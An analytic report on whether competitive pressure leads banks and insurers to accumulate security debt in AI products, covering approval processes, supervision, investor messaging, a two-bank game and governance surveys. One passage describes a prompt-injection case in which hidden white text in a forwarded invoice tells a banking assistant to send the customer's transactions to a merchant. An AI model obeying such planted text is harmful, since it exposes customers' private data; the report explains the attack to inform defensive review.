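# Competitive pressure and security debt in the use of AI by banks and insurers

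## How a bank or insurer approves an AI product, and how security debt builds up

Banks and insurers use generative AI, which produces text, code or images, to answer customers, summarise documents, write software and help staff with loans and claims. Most of these products run on large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text in reply to text. Some are AI agents, which use an LLM to take actions through software tools, such as reading a customer's records or starting a payment. Before a firm releases a product, its staff carry out a security review of the product's design, access rights, data handling and resistance to attack. They should repeat the review after major changes.

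Security debt consists of the known or likely security weaknesses that a firm leaves unfixed when it releases a product. The firm must later fix them or deal with the incidents they cause. Investors, rivals and software vendors all push financial firms to release AI products quickly, and many people worry that the firms take on security debt as a result. The worry is plausible but hard to test, because firms rarely publish lists of their unfixed weaknesses, and because old computer systems, thin staffing or oversights can produce the same debt without competitive pressure. Any test has to start with the approval process, since that is where haste would do damage.

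### From proposal to release

A hypothetical but ordinary product is an assistant in a bank's app that answers customers' questions in writing, using an LLM rented from an outside vendor. *New, Modified, or Expanded Bank Products and Services* (2017), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, outlines the approval steps. It applies to any product that is new to the bank or substantially changed. The bulletin predates today's LLM products, but it already listed artificial intelligence among the technologies reshaping the industry.

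A business owner, here a manager in customer service, writes the proposal for the assistant. Under the bulletin, the proposal should include evidence of customer demand, expected costs, revenue targets and an assessment of the bank's competitive position. Competition is therefore a legitimate consideration from the start. The plan should also include the measures the bank would use to decide whether to withdraw the product, and the extra cost of training, audit and compliance. If the proposal leaves out those costs, the product looks cheaper than it is, and the reviewers discover the shortfall later.

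Next the owner consults the rest of the bank. The bulletin lists thirteen functions, from marketing and accounting to legal, independent risk management and information security. For the assistant, the security staff would trace what the bank's own software adds to a customer's message, what is sent to the vendor, and who can read the stored copies. They would also try to make the assistant reveal another customer's data. Each weakness they find becomes a "finding", graded by severity. The bank can then fix the finding before release, set a date for fixing it afterwards, or accept the risk. The OCC's handbook on corporate and risk governance, written for its examiners, who inspect banks, says management should have a process for authorising and documenting exceptions to the bank's risk limits. Security debt becomes official when the bank grants such an exception, though the exception may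 be sensible.

Validation is a separate job in which independent testers check whether a model is sound and fit for its stated use. It is part of model risk management, a bank's rules for listing, testing, approving and monitoring the models it relies on. The assistant's validators might collect several hundred questions with known answers, about overdraft fees or the deadline for disputing a charge, and score the replies. They might also reword each question to see whether the answer changes. Attack testing is not clearly the job of either the validators or the security staff, so each team can assume that the other has done it. US banks get limited help here from their supervisors. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance issued jointly with two other federal agencies, does not cover generative or agentic AI, as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many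 questions unanswered* (2026) points out.

Because the LLM belongs to a vendor, the bank also has to manage third-party risk, the risk of relying on vendors and on the vendors' own suppliers. The OCC bulletin tells banks to examine a vendor's management, reputation, finances and product performance, to have a written contract and a plan for the vendor's failure, and to avoid relying too heavily on the vendor's own assurances. It adds that risk may be higher with "turnkey" products, which vendors design to require little work from the bank. An LLM behind a ready-made chat window fits that description well. The bank could usefully ask the vendor whether it keeps customers' messages or trains future models on them, which other companies host the system, and how much notice it gives before changing the model.

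Lawyers and compliance staff look at privacy, record-keeping and consumer protection. If the assistant misstates a fee, the bank has misinformed the customer. Internal audit's main task is to check that the other teams did their work and to report to the board of directors, but the bulletin also lists audit among the functions to consult before launch. These two roles can conflict, because an auditor who helped shape a product later has to judge it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's standard-setting body, updated its position in July 2026. Its *Statements of Position* call for safeguards whenever the head of audit also takes on risk-management duties.

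The bank should release a product only after testing it properly, training staff and planning how to pull it if the launch goes wrong. It should then test its controls periodically. Under the bulletin, management should also discuss significant new products with the bank's OCC supervisors before development starts.

The bulletin covers only banks. State supervisors oversee insurers, but an insurer launching the same assistant has the same kinds of work to divide among its staff.

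### The three lines of defence and the power to stop a release

Risk managers call this division of labour the "three lines of defence". In the OCC handbook's version, the first line is the business units that create a risk and must manage it. The second line oversees and assesses the risk independently of those units. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance that the other two work. The customer-service manager is in the first line and the validators are in the second. Security staff are harder to place, because engineers who build the assistant's defences do first-line work and colleagues who challenge those defences do second-line work, and in a small bank they may be the same people. The handbook says that many banks have never formally adopted the three lines, though most have the basic elements, and that smaller banks often build their risk controls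 into the business units.

*Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, an article by the consultancy McKinsey based on a survey of European banks, describes how large banks apply the scheme to AI. The business unit is responsible for each use of AI, including monitoring and incidents. A central AI team, which some banks call "line 1.5", supplies shared tools and standards. The second line decides which uses count as models, sets the tests each model must pass based on its importance, and independently validates the models.

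The 2017 bulletin requires consultation and review but gives no single function a veto. A bank's own policies may provide one, for instance if they don't allow a launch date to be set for any product with an open finding of the highest severity. Otherwise, a security reviewer who objects must persuade the business owner or take the matter higher. In larger banks, the objection goes through the chief risk executive, who should have "unfettered access" to the board, according to the handbook. The board can postpone a decision when management has given it too little information, and it can temporarily suspend an activity that is breaching risk limits.

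The largest banks face firmer expectations. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the OCC's "heightened standards" say that these banks should have a formal written framework governing the three lines, and that the board should oppose management's decisions where necessary. But boards meet infrequently and see summaries. A disagreement over a single finding in a chatbot will usually be settled well below the board, between a manager trying to meet a launch date and a reviewer who has other work waiting. If competitive pressure does weaken security review, it probably does so at that level, through a lower severity grade or a generous exception, and leaves little trace outside the bank.

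### What changes when the product is an LLM or an agent

Banks built these procedures around models such as credit scores. A traditional scoring model takes in a fixed set of numbers and returns a score. The same inputs produce the same score, and the model doesn't change until somebody at the bank changes it. Validators can test it thoroughly, approve it and review it again in a year.

An LLM can give different answers to the same question, and a small change in wording can alter the answer more. Nobody can list in advance everything customers will type. Testing therefore produces a rate, such as the share of replies that misstated a fee, and somebody has to decide what rate is tolerable. McKinsey reports that leading banks are adding tests for sensitivity to wording, repeatability, and handling of hostile inputs. It also recommends continuous monitoring after release, because a test done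 before launch soon goes out of date.

The product may also change after the bank has tested it. The assistant consists of the vendor's model, the bank's standing instructions to that model, a store of documents, some fixed rules and connections to other software, and a change to any of them can alter its behaviour. The bank controls several of these parts but not the model, whose inner workings it cannot see. If the vendor replaces the model with a newer version, the bank's earlier test results no longer describe the product in use. The older procedures are poorly suited to this kind of change. The OCC bulletin calls for a new review when a product differs substantially in its nature, purpose, scale or use, but the assistant looks the same after a vendor's update, so the update may not trigger a review.

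An LLM receives its owner's instructions, the customer's message and any document it has fetched as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to follow. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the system reads so that the system follows it as if its user or owner had written it. For example, a customer might forward a merchant's invoice that contains an instruction hidden in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to include the customer's recent transactions in its reply to the merchant. Programmers long ago dealt with a similar attack on databases by sending commands and data separately. An LLM has only one channel for both, so developers can make prompt injection harder but cannot rule it out. Researchers have measured how often these attacks succeed against banking agents.

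The harm from a successful attack depends on what the bank allows the assistant to do. If the assistant can read only the bank's public web pages, the worst result is a wrong or embarrassing answer. If it can read account records, the same attack can expose private data. If it can change a postal address or start a payment, the attack can trigger a change or payment that the bank may be unable to reverse. The model may be identical in all three cases, so McKinsey advises banks to grade the risk of each use separately, with criteria that include the system's autonomy and the sensitivity of its data. A security reviewer would go further and check each permission, including whether the assistant can reach one customer's records or everyone's, whether payments have a limit, and whether a person must confirm them.

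Many banks have not yet adapted their model governance to generative AI. In McKinsey's survey, 29 per cent of European banks had updated it for the risks of generative AI, 18 per cent had specific validation standards, and 4 per cent had dedicated validation tools. Annual validation volumes had risen by more than 10 per cent in a year, and about 80 per cent of the banks expected more models to need validation in the next. McKinsey sells services in this field, and a bank without special standards may still test its assistant carefully under general ones. The figures show that reviewers have a growing workload and few methods designed for generative AI, but not whether anybody shortened a review to meet a launch date.

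### Security debt and its arithmetic

The term "security debt" comes from "technical debt", a metaphor that the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 in an account of building software for managing investment portfolios. Cunningham compared releasing imperfect first-version code to borrowing money. A little debt speeds the work if the team soon repays it by rewriting the code. Until the team does, every later change takes longer, and that extra time is the interest on the debt.

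Security debt is like a loan in that the bank gets its assistant to customers earlier and owes the repair. The comparison fits less well for repayment, because a borrower knows the interest rate and the payment date, whereas an unfixed security weakness may cause no losses for years and then a large one in a single afternoon. Part of that loss may fall on customers who never agreed to take the risk.

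Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), a report by a company that sells security testing, uses "security debt" more narrowly, to mean known flaws left open for more than a year. By that measure, 82 per cent of the organisations it studied had security debt, up from 74 per cent a year earlier. The broader definition also covers a flaw that a bank knowingly released last week.

A hypothetical example shows how the debt grows. A firm makes 12 releases a quarter, counting new products and significant changes, and its reviewers record 5 findings in each, or 60 in total. The repair team can fix 45 a quarter, so the other 15 join a backlog that reaches 60 after a year. If the firm then doubles its releases without expanding the repair team, and reviewers still record 5 findings in each, the backlog grows by 75 a quarter.

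| Illustrative case | Findings per quarter | Fixed per quarter | Added to backlog per quarter | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 releases, 5 findings each | 60 | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| 24 releases, 5 findings each | 120 | 45 | 75 | 300 |

Releases have doubled, and the debt grows five times as fast. Each quarter it grows by the number of releases times the findings per release, minus the number of fixes. When fixes nearly keep pace with findings, the debt grows slowly, but any increase in findings adds to that growth in full unless fixes also increase. To hold growth at the old 15 a quarter, the team would have to fix 105 findings a quarter instead of 45. The firm could also build more carefully to reduce findings, but it would have to get them down to 2.5 per release just to keep growth at 15.

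Fixed repair capacity is a strong assumption. Veracode reports capacity as a share, with the median organisation fixing around 10 per cent of its flaws a month. If 20 new findings arrive each month and a tenth of all open findings are fixed, the backlog climbs towards 200 and levels off, because at that size repairs equal new findings. Doubling the releases doubles this ceiling to 400. Faster release therefore raises the debt under either assumption, but the debt grows without limit only if capacity is fixed. Real backlogs seem to include some flaws that are especially slow to be fixed. Fixing a steady tenth a month would leave about 28 per cent of flaws open after a year, but Veracode found that about 42 per cent lasted that long.

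A count of findings also gives each one equal weight. Fifteen minor configuration errors may matter less than one flaw that lets the assistant read any customer's account. Veracode classed 11.3 per cent of flaws as both severe and likely to attract attackers, up from 8.3 per cent the year before. Code from outside suppliers accounted for about 9 per cent of all security debt but 66 per cent of the most dangerous debt, which is a problem for banks that build on other companies' software.

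The recorded backlog omits undiscovered flaws, so it can grow more slowly while security gets worse. Suppose that the reviewers in the second case, with twice the releases to examine, spend less time on each and record 3 findings per release instead of 5. The recorded backlog now grows by 27 a quarter instead of 75, which a manager would see as an improvement, but 48 more flaws reach customers unrecorded every quarter. The backlog can also grow because testing improves, which Veracode gives as one reason for the rise in recorded debt, alongside faster releases and more complex software. A growing backlog can therefore mean either that security is getting worse or that testing is finding more of the flaws. Veracode's data cover all industries and do not measure competition, so they cannot show which applies to banks' AI products.

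### Who supervises whom, and what an examiner can demand

If a firm's own reviewers let security debt accumulate, its supervisor may object. In the United States, several agencies supervise banks and insurers. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The OCC supervises national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises the state-chartered banks that have not joined the System. State banking departments charter state banks and examine them alongside the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and state insurance departments supervise insurers.

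What these agencies can demand depends on whether they are relying on a law, a regulation or supervisory guidance. Laws passed by Congress or a state legislature bind firms, and so do the regulations that agencies issue under those laws, normally after inviting public comment. Supervisory guidance is an agency's published view of good practice, and the FDIC (2021) confirmed in a regulation that its own guidance lacks the force of law. Two bankers' associations had petitioned for such rules. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Issue Final Rules Clarifying Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), the OCC and two other agencies issued theirs on the same day, and all four confirmed that they do not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. The OCC's 2017 bulletin on new products is guidance, so a bank could skip several of the steps described above without breaking any law.

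The heightened standards for large banks are guidelines rather than regulations, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that a bank that ignores them can face informal enforcement, and then a public order if it still does not comply. The standards generally apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The OCC (2025) has proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion, which would exempt all but the largest banks.

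A newer regulation, the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), bears more directly on security debt because it limits what examiners may formally criticise. It took effect on 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). A "matter requiring attention" is a written criticism that goes to the bank's board and that the bank must act on. Examiners may now issue one only if the bank has actually broken a banking or banking-related law, or if it has departed from generally accepted standards of prudence in a way that has materially harmed its finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or presents a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. To call a practice "unsafe or unsound", which can lead to a binding order, the agencies must show that material financial harm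 is likely or has already happened, or that the practice presents a material risk to the fund. The Federal Reserve did not join the regulation but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

Security weaknesses can meet these tests. The OCC and FDIC give the example of unsupported operating systems and poor patching, which attackers commonly exploit and other controls may not compensate for. The agencies will also apply a lower threshold of harm to riskier institutions. Most entries in the assistant's backlog would still not meet the tests. An examiner with sixty middling findings at a large, profitable bank would struggle to show material financial harm. A leak of customer data might qualify by the other route, if it broke a banking law and affected customers more than minimally. Otherwise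 the examiner can offer a "supervisory observation", a term from the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), and the bank decides whether to act on it.

Some commenters on the draft regulation feared that it would encourage banks to improve their financial results at the expense of controls. The agencies replied that they expect banks to operate prudently and that they would deal with any material financial risk that arose. Other commenters argued that weak policies and procedures give early warning of financial trouble, but the agencies said this did not match their supervisory experience.

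## What banks tell investors about AI, and whether it hurries security review

A bank's examiners can read its open security findings and exceptions, but its investors cannot. Investors judge the bank's AI work by what its executives announce, such as budgets, user numbers and new products. If investors praise speed and cannot see the security reviews, managers have a reason to shorten them, though there is little evidence on whether they do.

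This section uses JPMorganChase, the largest bank in the United States, as its main case because its executives have spoken to shareholders about AI at length and the bank has also had to describe the risks in a legal filing.

### What JPMorgan tells its shareholders

At JPMorgan's investor event on 23 February 2026, the chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said that the bank expected to spend about $19.8 billion on technology during the year, up 10 per cent, and that it had doubled the number of AI uses in production (JPMorganChase, *2026 Company Update Transcript*, 2026). The $19.8 billion covers all of the bank's technology, not just AI, and Barnum attributed part of the increase to ordinary inflation and more expensive memory chips.

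Analysts wanted to know what the AI spending was achieving. Mike Mayo of Wells Fargo asked Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chairman and chief executive, for a scorecard that outsiders could check. Dimon replied that the bank estimates the financial value of some AI projects but leaves out certain generative AI gains because they are "too vague". The example was time saved by LLM Suite, the bank's internal generative AI platform. About 150,000 people use it every week, and they think it saves them four hours each. If they are right, it saves 600,000 hours a week, the working time of 15,000 people on a 40-hour week.

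The bank's executives are less cautious about speed. In his April *Chairman and CEO Letter to Shareholders*, Dimon (2026) presented "how to implement AI properly and fast" as a problem the bank has to solve. He tied the bank's success to designing and releasing products quickly, with AI in everything it does, and called for small teams with the authority to act like Navy SEALs. The teams would include technology, AI and marketing staff, subject experts "and others", who may include security reviewers. A reviewer on the team can raise problems early, which makes the review faster, but may also find it harder to hold up colleagues' work.

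Piepszak (2026), JPMorgan's chief operating officer, wrote in *Letter to Shareholders* that the bank can now turn ideas into products in weeks or months, where it once took years. Piepszak also promised safeguards and wrote that security must grow along with AI agents, but gave no figure for how long reviews take. If development shrinks from two years to three months, the review has to fit into those three months too. The bank could manage that with more reviewers, better automated tests or an earlier start. It could also review less, and shareholders would be unable to tell which it had done.

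The legal filing gives a gloomier account. Listed companies in the United States file an annual report, called a Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates what they tell investors. It lists "risk factors", things that could hurt the business. JPMorgan's filing for 2025 was its first to list AI as a separate risk factor, according to Raman Jones's article *AI won't stay in its risk category* (2026) in the trade publication WatersTechnology.

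In that risk factor, JPMorganChase warns of AI failures resulting from "rapid deployment, insufficient testing" and other causes, which could disrupt operations, compromise private data or cause erroneous transactions. It singles out AI agents, which could expose the bank to attack or data loss without safeguards on what they can access and do. In the same list, the bank warns of the opposite risk, that competitors may deploy AI "more quickly or effectively" and take market share. It repeats this warning for generative AI in a separate risk factor on competition.

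This is weak evidence that the bank has rushed anything. Companies write risk factors broadly, partly to guard against later claims that they hid a danger, and the whole AI passage is about what could happen. Elsewhere in the filing, JPMorgan states that failures to identify or control the risks of new products and technologies have already had consequences of the kind it lists, which include fraud losses and regulatory intervention. It gives no dates or examples and does not link them to AI. It also says that it could become more vulnerable to attack if it fails to address "known vulnerabilities" or complete security improvements in time. That fairly describes security debt, but JPMorgan gives no amount.

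### Why announcements favour speed

Investors cannot observe a bank's ability to profit from AI, so they treat its announcements as signals of that ability. A signal is more convincing when it would be expensive to fake. A large AI budget is therefore more convincing than a count of AI uses, which a bank can easily inflate because it decides what to count.

Other large banks publish similar counts, several of which Almazora (2026) collected in *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking*, for the trade publication InvestmentNews. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told investors that more than 200,000 employees use AI tools and enter over 400,000 prompts a day, or roughly two per user. The bank had more than 300 approved uses of AI, including 114 generative AI applications, of which 34 were fully implemented. Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser,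 said nearly nine in ten employees use the bank's AI tools, and credited the tools with speeding up product development. JPMorgan's executives cited nearly 1,000 live uses. These figures cannot show which bank is ahead, because an approved use may not be live and a live use may not be fully implemented.

Rankings have a similar weakness. JPMorganChase advertises a first place for overall AI capabilities in its *Annual Report 2025*, alongside its first places in retail deposits and small-business banking. An outside ranker can count specialists hired, products launched and papers published, but cannot easily count the weaknesses that a security team fixed before a release, so careful review does little for a bank's rank.

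Analysts press banks both to show that they are moving fast on AI and to justify what they spend. At the February event, Mayo asked why JPMorgan would be an "AI winner" when many investors expected banks to lose. Dimon answered that the bank might win in 75 areas out of 100 and lose in 25. On an earnings call a month earlier, he had defended $18 billion of technology spending, according to EMARKETER's *Dimon frames AI as a core strategic priority for JPMorgan*. Pressure to justify spending could damage security review too, since reviewers cost money and their best work gives the bank nothing to announce.

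Banks also face pressure from rivals and from software vendors competing to sell to them. At the February event, Dimon recalled that JPMorgan had once told itself that payment companies such as Stripe and PayPal did not affect it. It had since been beaten badly in some areas. He said the bank would not make that mistake again. He also said that JPMorgan would not do things "the wrong way for the wrong reason", though he was talking about lending at that point.

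The law punishes banks and other companies for lying about AI, which limits what they can announce. In March 2024 the SEC settled two cases of "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about the use of AI. Delphia, an investment adviser, had made false claims about using AI and its clients' data to choose investments. Global Predictions, another adviser, had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Together they paid $400,000 in penalties. In January 2025 the SEC settled a similar case, without a fine, against Presto Automation, which sells voice-ordering technology to restaurants. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app. They alleged that the founder had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases, when contract workers were making them by hand.

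None of these four companies was a bank, and all four cases concerned whether the AI existed or worked as advertised. They did not address a bank that truthfully announces a new assistant but doesn't say how many security findings it left unresolved. The threat of an AI-washing case may even encourage launches, because a company that has promised an AI product faces less legal risk once it has released one.

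### A game with two banks

A simple game with invented numbers shows how two banks could both rush the release of a nearly ready AI assistant, even though both would be better off finishing their security reviews. Each bank must decide without knowing the other's decision. If both review, each earns 5. If only one rushes, it takes customers from its rival and earns 6, while the rival earns 2. If both rush, neither gains an advantage, customers make less use of two poorly finished products, and each bank earns 3.

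The table gives one bank's earnings, first without any cost from security incidents and then with a cost of 2 for a bank that rushes.

| The bank's choice | Rival reviews | Rival rushes | Rival reviews, with incident cost | Rival rushes, with incident cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Rush | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Without the incident cost, a bank earns more by rushing whatever its rival does. It earns 6 instead of 5 if the rival reviews, and 3 instead of 2 if the rival rushes. Both banks therefore rush and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 5 each if both had reviewed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With the incident cost, the dilemma disappears because a bank earns more by reviewing, 5 instead of 4 if the rival reviews and 2 instead of 1 if the rival rushes.

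The two banks compete equally hard in both versions, but the share of the damage that falls on the bank that caused it differs. In this game rushing gains a bank 1 in either case, so a bank reviews if it expects incidents to cost it more than 1 and rushes if it expects them to cost less. If a serious incident would cost a bank 20, managers who put the chance of one at 10 per cent expect a cost of 2 and review, while managers who put it at 4 per cent expect a cost of 0.8 and rush. They would also rush if the expected cost were 2 but customers bore more than half of it. A manager who expects to collect a bonus this year and change jobs before anything goes wrong may care about even less of the cost.

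It is hard to say how much real banks bear. Deloitte's *Banking on trust* (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach in financial services at $5.56 million in 2025. JPMorgan earned $57 billion that year, so the average breach would cost it less than an hour's profit. A breach at a bank with more than 80 million consumer customers could be far larger than average, and even an average one would matter to a small bank. Customers might also leave. Deloitte cites a survey of over 9,500 consumers in which 84 per cent said they would switch providers if their data was mishandled, but they may not go to the trouble of moving their accounts.

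The game also assumes that the banks play only once. Real banks release products year after year, and a bank could respond to a rival's rush by rushing every later product. In the version without incident costs, a bank that rushed first would then gain 1 immediately but lose 2 in every later round, because it would earn 3 instead of 5. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the round before, the later losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*). They outweigh the gain when *d* is more than one third, so even fairly impatient banks could deter each other from rushing. But each bank would have to know when the other had rushed, and banks do not publish their reviews.

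A third assumption is that review takes time and that the first bank to launch wins customers. Either part could be false. Many people keep the same bank for years, so a bank that launches its assistant three months late may lose no customers. Careful preparation can also save time later if it spares the bank from withdrawing and rebuilding a product. Finally, the game ignores the possibility that one bank's leak makes customers distrust every bank's assistant. A bank that reviewed its assistant would then suffer too, which weakens its reward for being careful.

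### What the surveys measured

A direct test of the claim would use banks' private records to check whether their reviews became shorter, or their exceptions more generous, after a rival launched a similar product. Economists have not settled the wider question of how competition affects risk in banking. Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that competition had led US banks to take more risk, because it lowered the value of their franchises and left them with less to lose. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued in 2005 that competition can make banks safer, because it lowers loan rates and gives borrowers less reason to take risks. Both arguments concern lending. Keeley's resembles the game above, where a bank with less to lose is more likely to rush, but the analogy can't replace data on AI.

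The available evidence consists of surveys about adoption and controls, mostly from companies that sell help with the problems they describe. The most striking figure appeared in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. A kill switch is a way to shut down a model or agent quickly when it misbehaves. If 72 per cent of banks had released AI systems they could not turn off, that would be alarming evidence of security debt.

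Wolters Kluwer surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April 2026 for its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) and asked in which of four areas of incident response their institution was "least prepared". About 38 per cent chose reporting AI failures to regulators and 34 per cent chose kill-switch protocols. The headline adds the two together, but the sum does not show that these respondents' banks were unprepared, because even a well-prepared bank has a weakest area. A banker whose bank has a working kill switch, but rehearses it less often than its other procedures, would still have picked it. The survey also cannot give a percentage of banks, because it counted individual respondents and several may work for the same bank.

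Wolters Kluwer (2026), which ran the survey, made a similar mistake in a press release of 28 May, when it described the 34 per cent as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The company sells compliance software and services to banks, so it benefits if they worry about gaps in their controls. The option closest to security review was preparedness for adversarial attacks, which fewer than 16 per cent chose. That is little reassurance, because respondents had to choose one option and may have thought this weakness serious but another slightly worse.

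Sultan Meghji, a technology consultant and former chief innovation officer of the FDIC, told American Banker that abruptly stopping an AI system while it is processing payments could itself cause an incident. He recommended graduated controls that slow or restrict the system before stopping it completely. A yes-or-no question about kill switches would not distinguish a bank with graduated controls from one with an untested switch.

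Another question in the Wolters Kluwer survey bears more directly on the causal claim. When asked which human factor most threatened their AI safety, 34 per cent of respondents chose automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output, and 27 per cent chose misaligned incentives. Wolters Kluwer warned against judging staff on speed and volume without also judging the quality of their decisions. The question did not distinguish between kinds of incentive, so some of the 27 per cent may have had launch deadlines in mind and others approval targets for loan officers.

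For its July 2026 report, Deloitte surveyed 135 senior leaders at large banks worldwide and scored the banks' AI governance on its own four-tier scale. Its headline finding, that 87 per cent of banks could improve, counts every bank below the top tier, including those in the "established" tier, which have formal policies and defined controls. A more useful finding is that 44 per cent of banks monitored the risks of AI agents throughout development and use, though the other 56 per cent may include banks with hardly any agents to monitor.

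Some of Deloitte's numbers are difficult to reconcile. It reports that 72 per cent of banks have fewer than half of their AI uses in a central register. If so, the average share registered could not exceed 64 per cent, even if every other bank had registered everything. Yet Deloitte gives averages of 68 per cent for the most important banks and 73 per cent for the others. It also says that weekly use of AI by bank employees doubled in a year, from 30 to 63 per cent, but according to a footnote, the earlier figure covers workers across financial services. The comparison therefore cannot show how fast use grew at banks.

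Among 111 senior executives, 16 per cent rated their bank's governance in the top tier, but none of the 24 heads of AI governance did. The heads of AI governance also gave lower scores for controls (58 against 67) and monitoring (55 against 66). They worked only at banks that regulators consider important to the financial system, so the two groups were not describing the same set of banks. Still, the people closest to the controls rated them lower, and senior executives usually speak to investors.

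Deloitte, which like McKinsey sells governance advice, argues that good governance speeds up AI adoption. Banks in its top governance tier had fully implemented AI in about five of ten business areas, more than twice as many as banks in the second-lowest tier. If better governance causes faster adoption, the trade-off in the two-bank game mostly does not exist. But banks that deploy a lot of AI have more reason to build controls, and rich, well-run banks may do more of both. Deloitte also estimates that ten extra points on its governance scale go with ten percentage points more revenue growth, which is too large to take at face value as an effect of governance.

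Incident counts also do not show whether security reviews are being hurried. Deloitte cites an OECD monitor in which publicly reported AI incidents and hazards in financial services rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2025. Use of AI and press interest in it also grew over those years. The total includes hazards, which are events that could have caused harm but may not have. To learn anything about hurried reviews from these figures, researchers would have to count only the failures that a review should have caught, and compare that count with the number of AI products in use.

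### Banks that move slowly

Much of the industry does not look rushed. Of the 148 financial institutions in Wolters Kluwer's *Q1 2026 banking compliance AI trend report* (2026), 31.8 per cent had AI or machine learning in production and another 29.1 per cent were running pilots. Nearly four in ten were doing neither, even though the question included machine learning, which banks have used for many years. Bank of America had fully implemented only 34 of its 114 generative AI applications. The other 80 might have been in careful review, short of money or no longer wanted, but the bank had clearly not put every idea straight into use.

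Banks that adopt AI slowly are not necessarily well prepared for it. In the same survey, Wolters Kluwer (2026) found that only 12.2 per cent of institutions called their AI strategy well defined and resourced. Deloitte suggests that a bank that waits too long may later rush under competitive pressure, without the safeguards it could have built in the meantime. It gives no example, but the idea is plausible because early, low-risk products give a bank's reviewers practice. If a late adopter starts with an agent that can move money, its reviewers have to learn on the most dangerous product.

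In December 2025 the OCC warned that banks can also run risks by underinvesting in technology. A bank that keeps an old fraud-detection system may miss thefts that a newer one would stop, and keeping old software leaves its flaws in place. JPMorgan's 10-K describes criminals using AI to analyse security patches and find the weaknesses they repair, which gives banks less time to install the patches. Barnum told investors that JPMorgan needs to modernise its applications and data to benefit from AI. If that work replaces insecure code, competition over AI could reduce some old security debt while adding new debt elsewhere.

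The expected financial returns give banks another reason to be patient. Almazora cites a survey by the investment firm D.A. Davidson in which bank executives expected AI to cut expenses by 4.5 to 5 per cent and raise revenue by 2.5 to 3 per cent over the next two to three years. Only 11 per cent of the banks said they could measure the savings today. Dimon has said that investors "don't uniquely benefit from AI", because he expects competition to pass most of the gains to customers. If every bank ends up with the same tools, a bank gains little by having them three months early, though a delay of the same length could still be costly if customers come to expect the new service.

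Executives also say that security comes first. *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs underscore security in AI plans* (Holland, 2026) reports that Lori Beer, JPMorgan's global chief information officer, told an industry conference in October 2026 that security has to be "front and center of everything we do". At the time, JPMorgan's LLM Suite supported 1,000 business applications, and the bank had barred outside agents from its systems. The ban is a better signal of caution than the remark because it has drawbacks for the bank and customers can notice it. Neither the ban nor the remark shows how thoroughly the bank reviewed the 1,000 applications.

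### Dimon's industry group

If banks are caught in something like the two-bank game, one way out is to agree on what they will all do. In July 2026 Dimon began calling the heads of other banks and of technology companies to propose a group on AI risk. By early August it had attracted more than 40 companies, according to a Reuters report that Almazora summarised. The group grew out of the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which JPMorgan had helped found with Mastercard and Berkshire Hathaway Energy. Its members were to share information about their uses of AI, its risks and the safeguards it needs, and to coordinate with federal regulators.

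The group seems to have formed mainly in response to the threat of cyberattacks. Reuters' sources mentioned recent attacks on water systems in Minnesota and other states. In July, Dimon had compared giving individuals access to Anthropic's advanced AI model Mythos to giving them ballistic missiles. Many of the members are energy, telecommunications and transport companies that do not compete with banks. Dimon's effort is therefore poor evidence that banks believe they are rushing their own products.

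A group of banks could still change the incentives. Banks that hear about each other's incidents may decide that one is more likely than they had thought, and in the game a rise in that estimate from 4 to 10 per cent was enough to make them review. A common list of safeguards would also give a security reviewer something to cite when a business manager says that no other bank insists on a particular test. But the list would be hard to enforce. A member can endorse it and still accept an exception the week before a launch, and the others will not find out unless the group makes members show their test results or lets an outsider inspect them. An agreement to delay products would be easier to check, since launches are public, but rivals who made one could face antitrust claims.

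## JPMorgan's 2025 letter to software suppliers and banks' dependence on AI vendors

Banks rent much of their AI from software companies, which also compete with one another. In April 2025 Patrick Opet (2025), JPMorgan's chief information security officer, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, which accused software companies of rushing out features at the expense of security. Critics accuse banks of much the same thing. A weakness in a vendor's product becomes part of the security debt of every bank that uses it, and the banks' own reviewers may never find it.

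### Opet's argument

Opet begins with the shift to "software as a service" (SaaS), in which the vendor runs the program and customers reach it over the internet. Vendors now mostly sell software this way, and often offer no other version. When software ran in many separate places, each with its own security practices, the damage from a single breach was limited. Now a few leading providers serve a great many firms, so a breach or outage at one provider can quickly spread to its customers.

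Opet then says that providers chase market share by adding features quickly, and that they often release products without security built in or switched on by default. Customers can have few alternatives even in a fiercely competitive industry if vendors fight to win customers who then find it expensive to leave. Opet doesn't explain why vendors fail to compete on security as well. A likely reason is that buyers can see features in a demonstration but cannot see how well the vendor tested its code. JPMorgan's investors have the same difficulty in judging the bank's own security.

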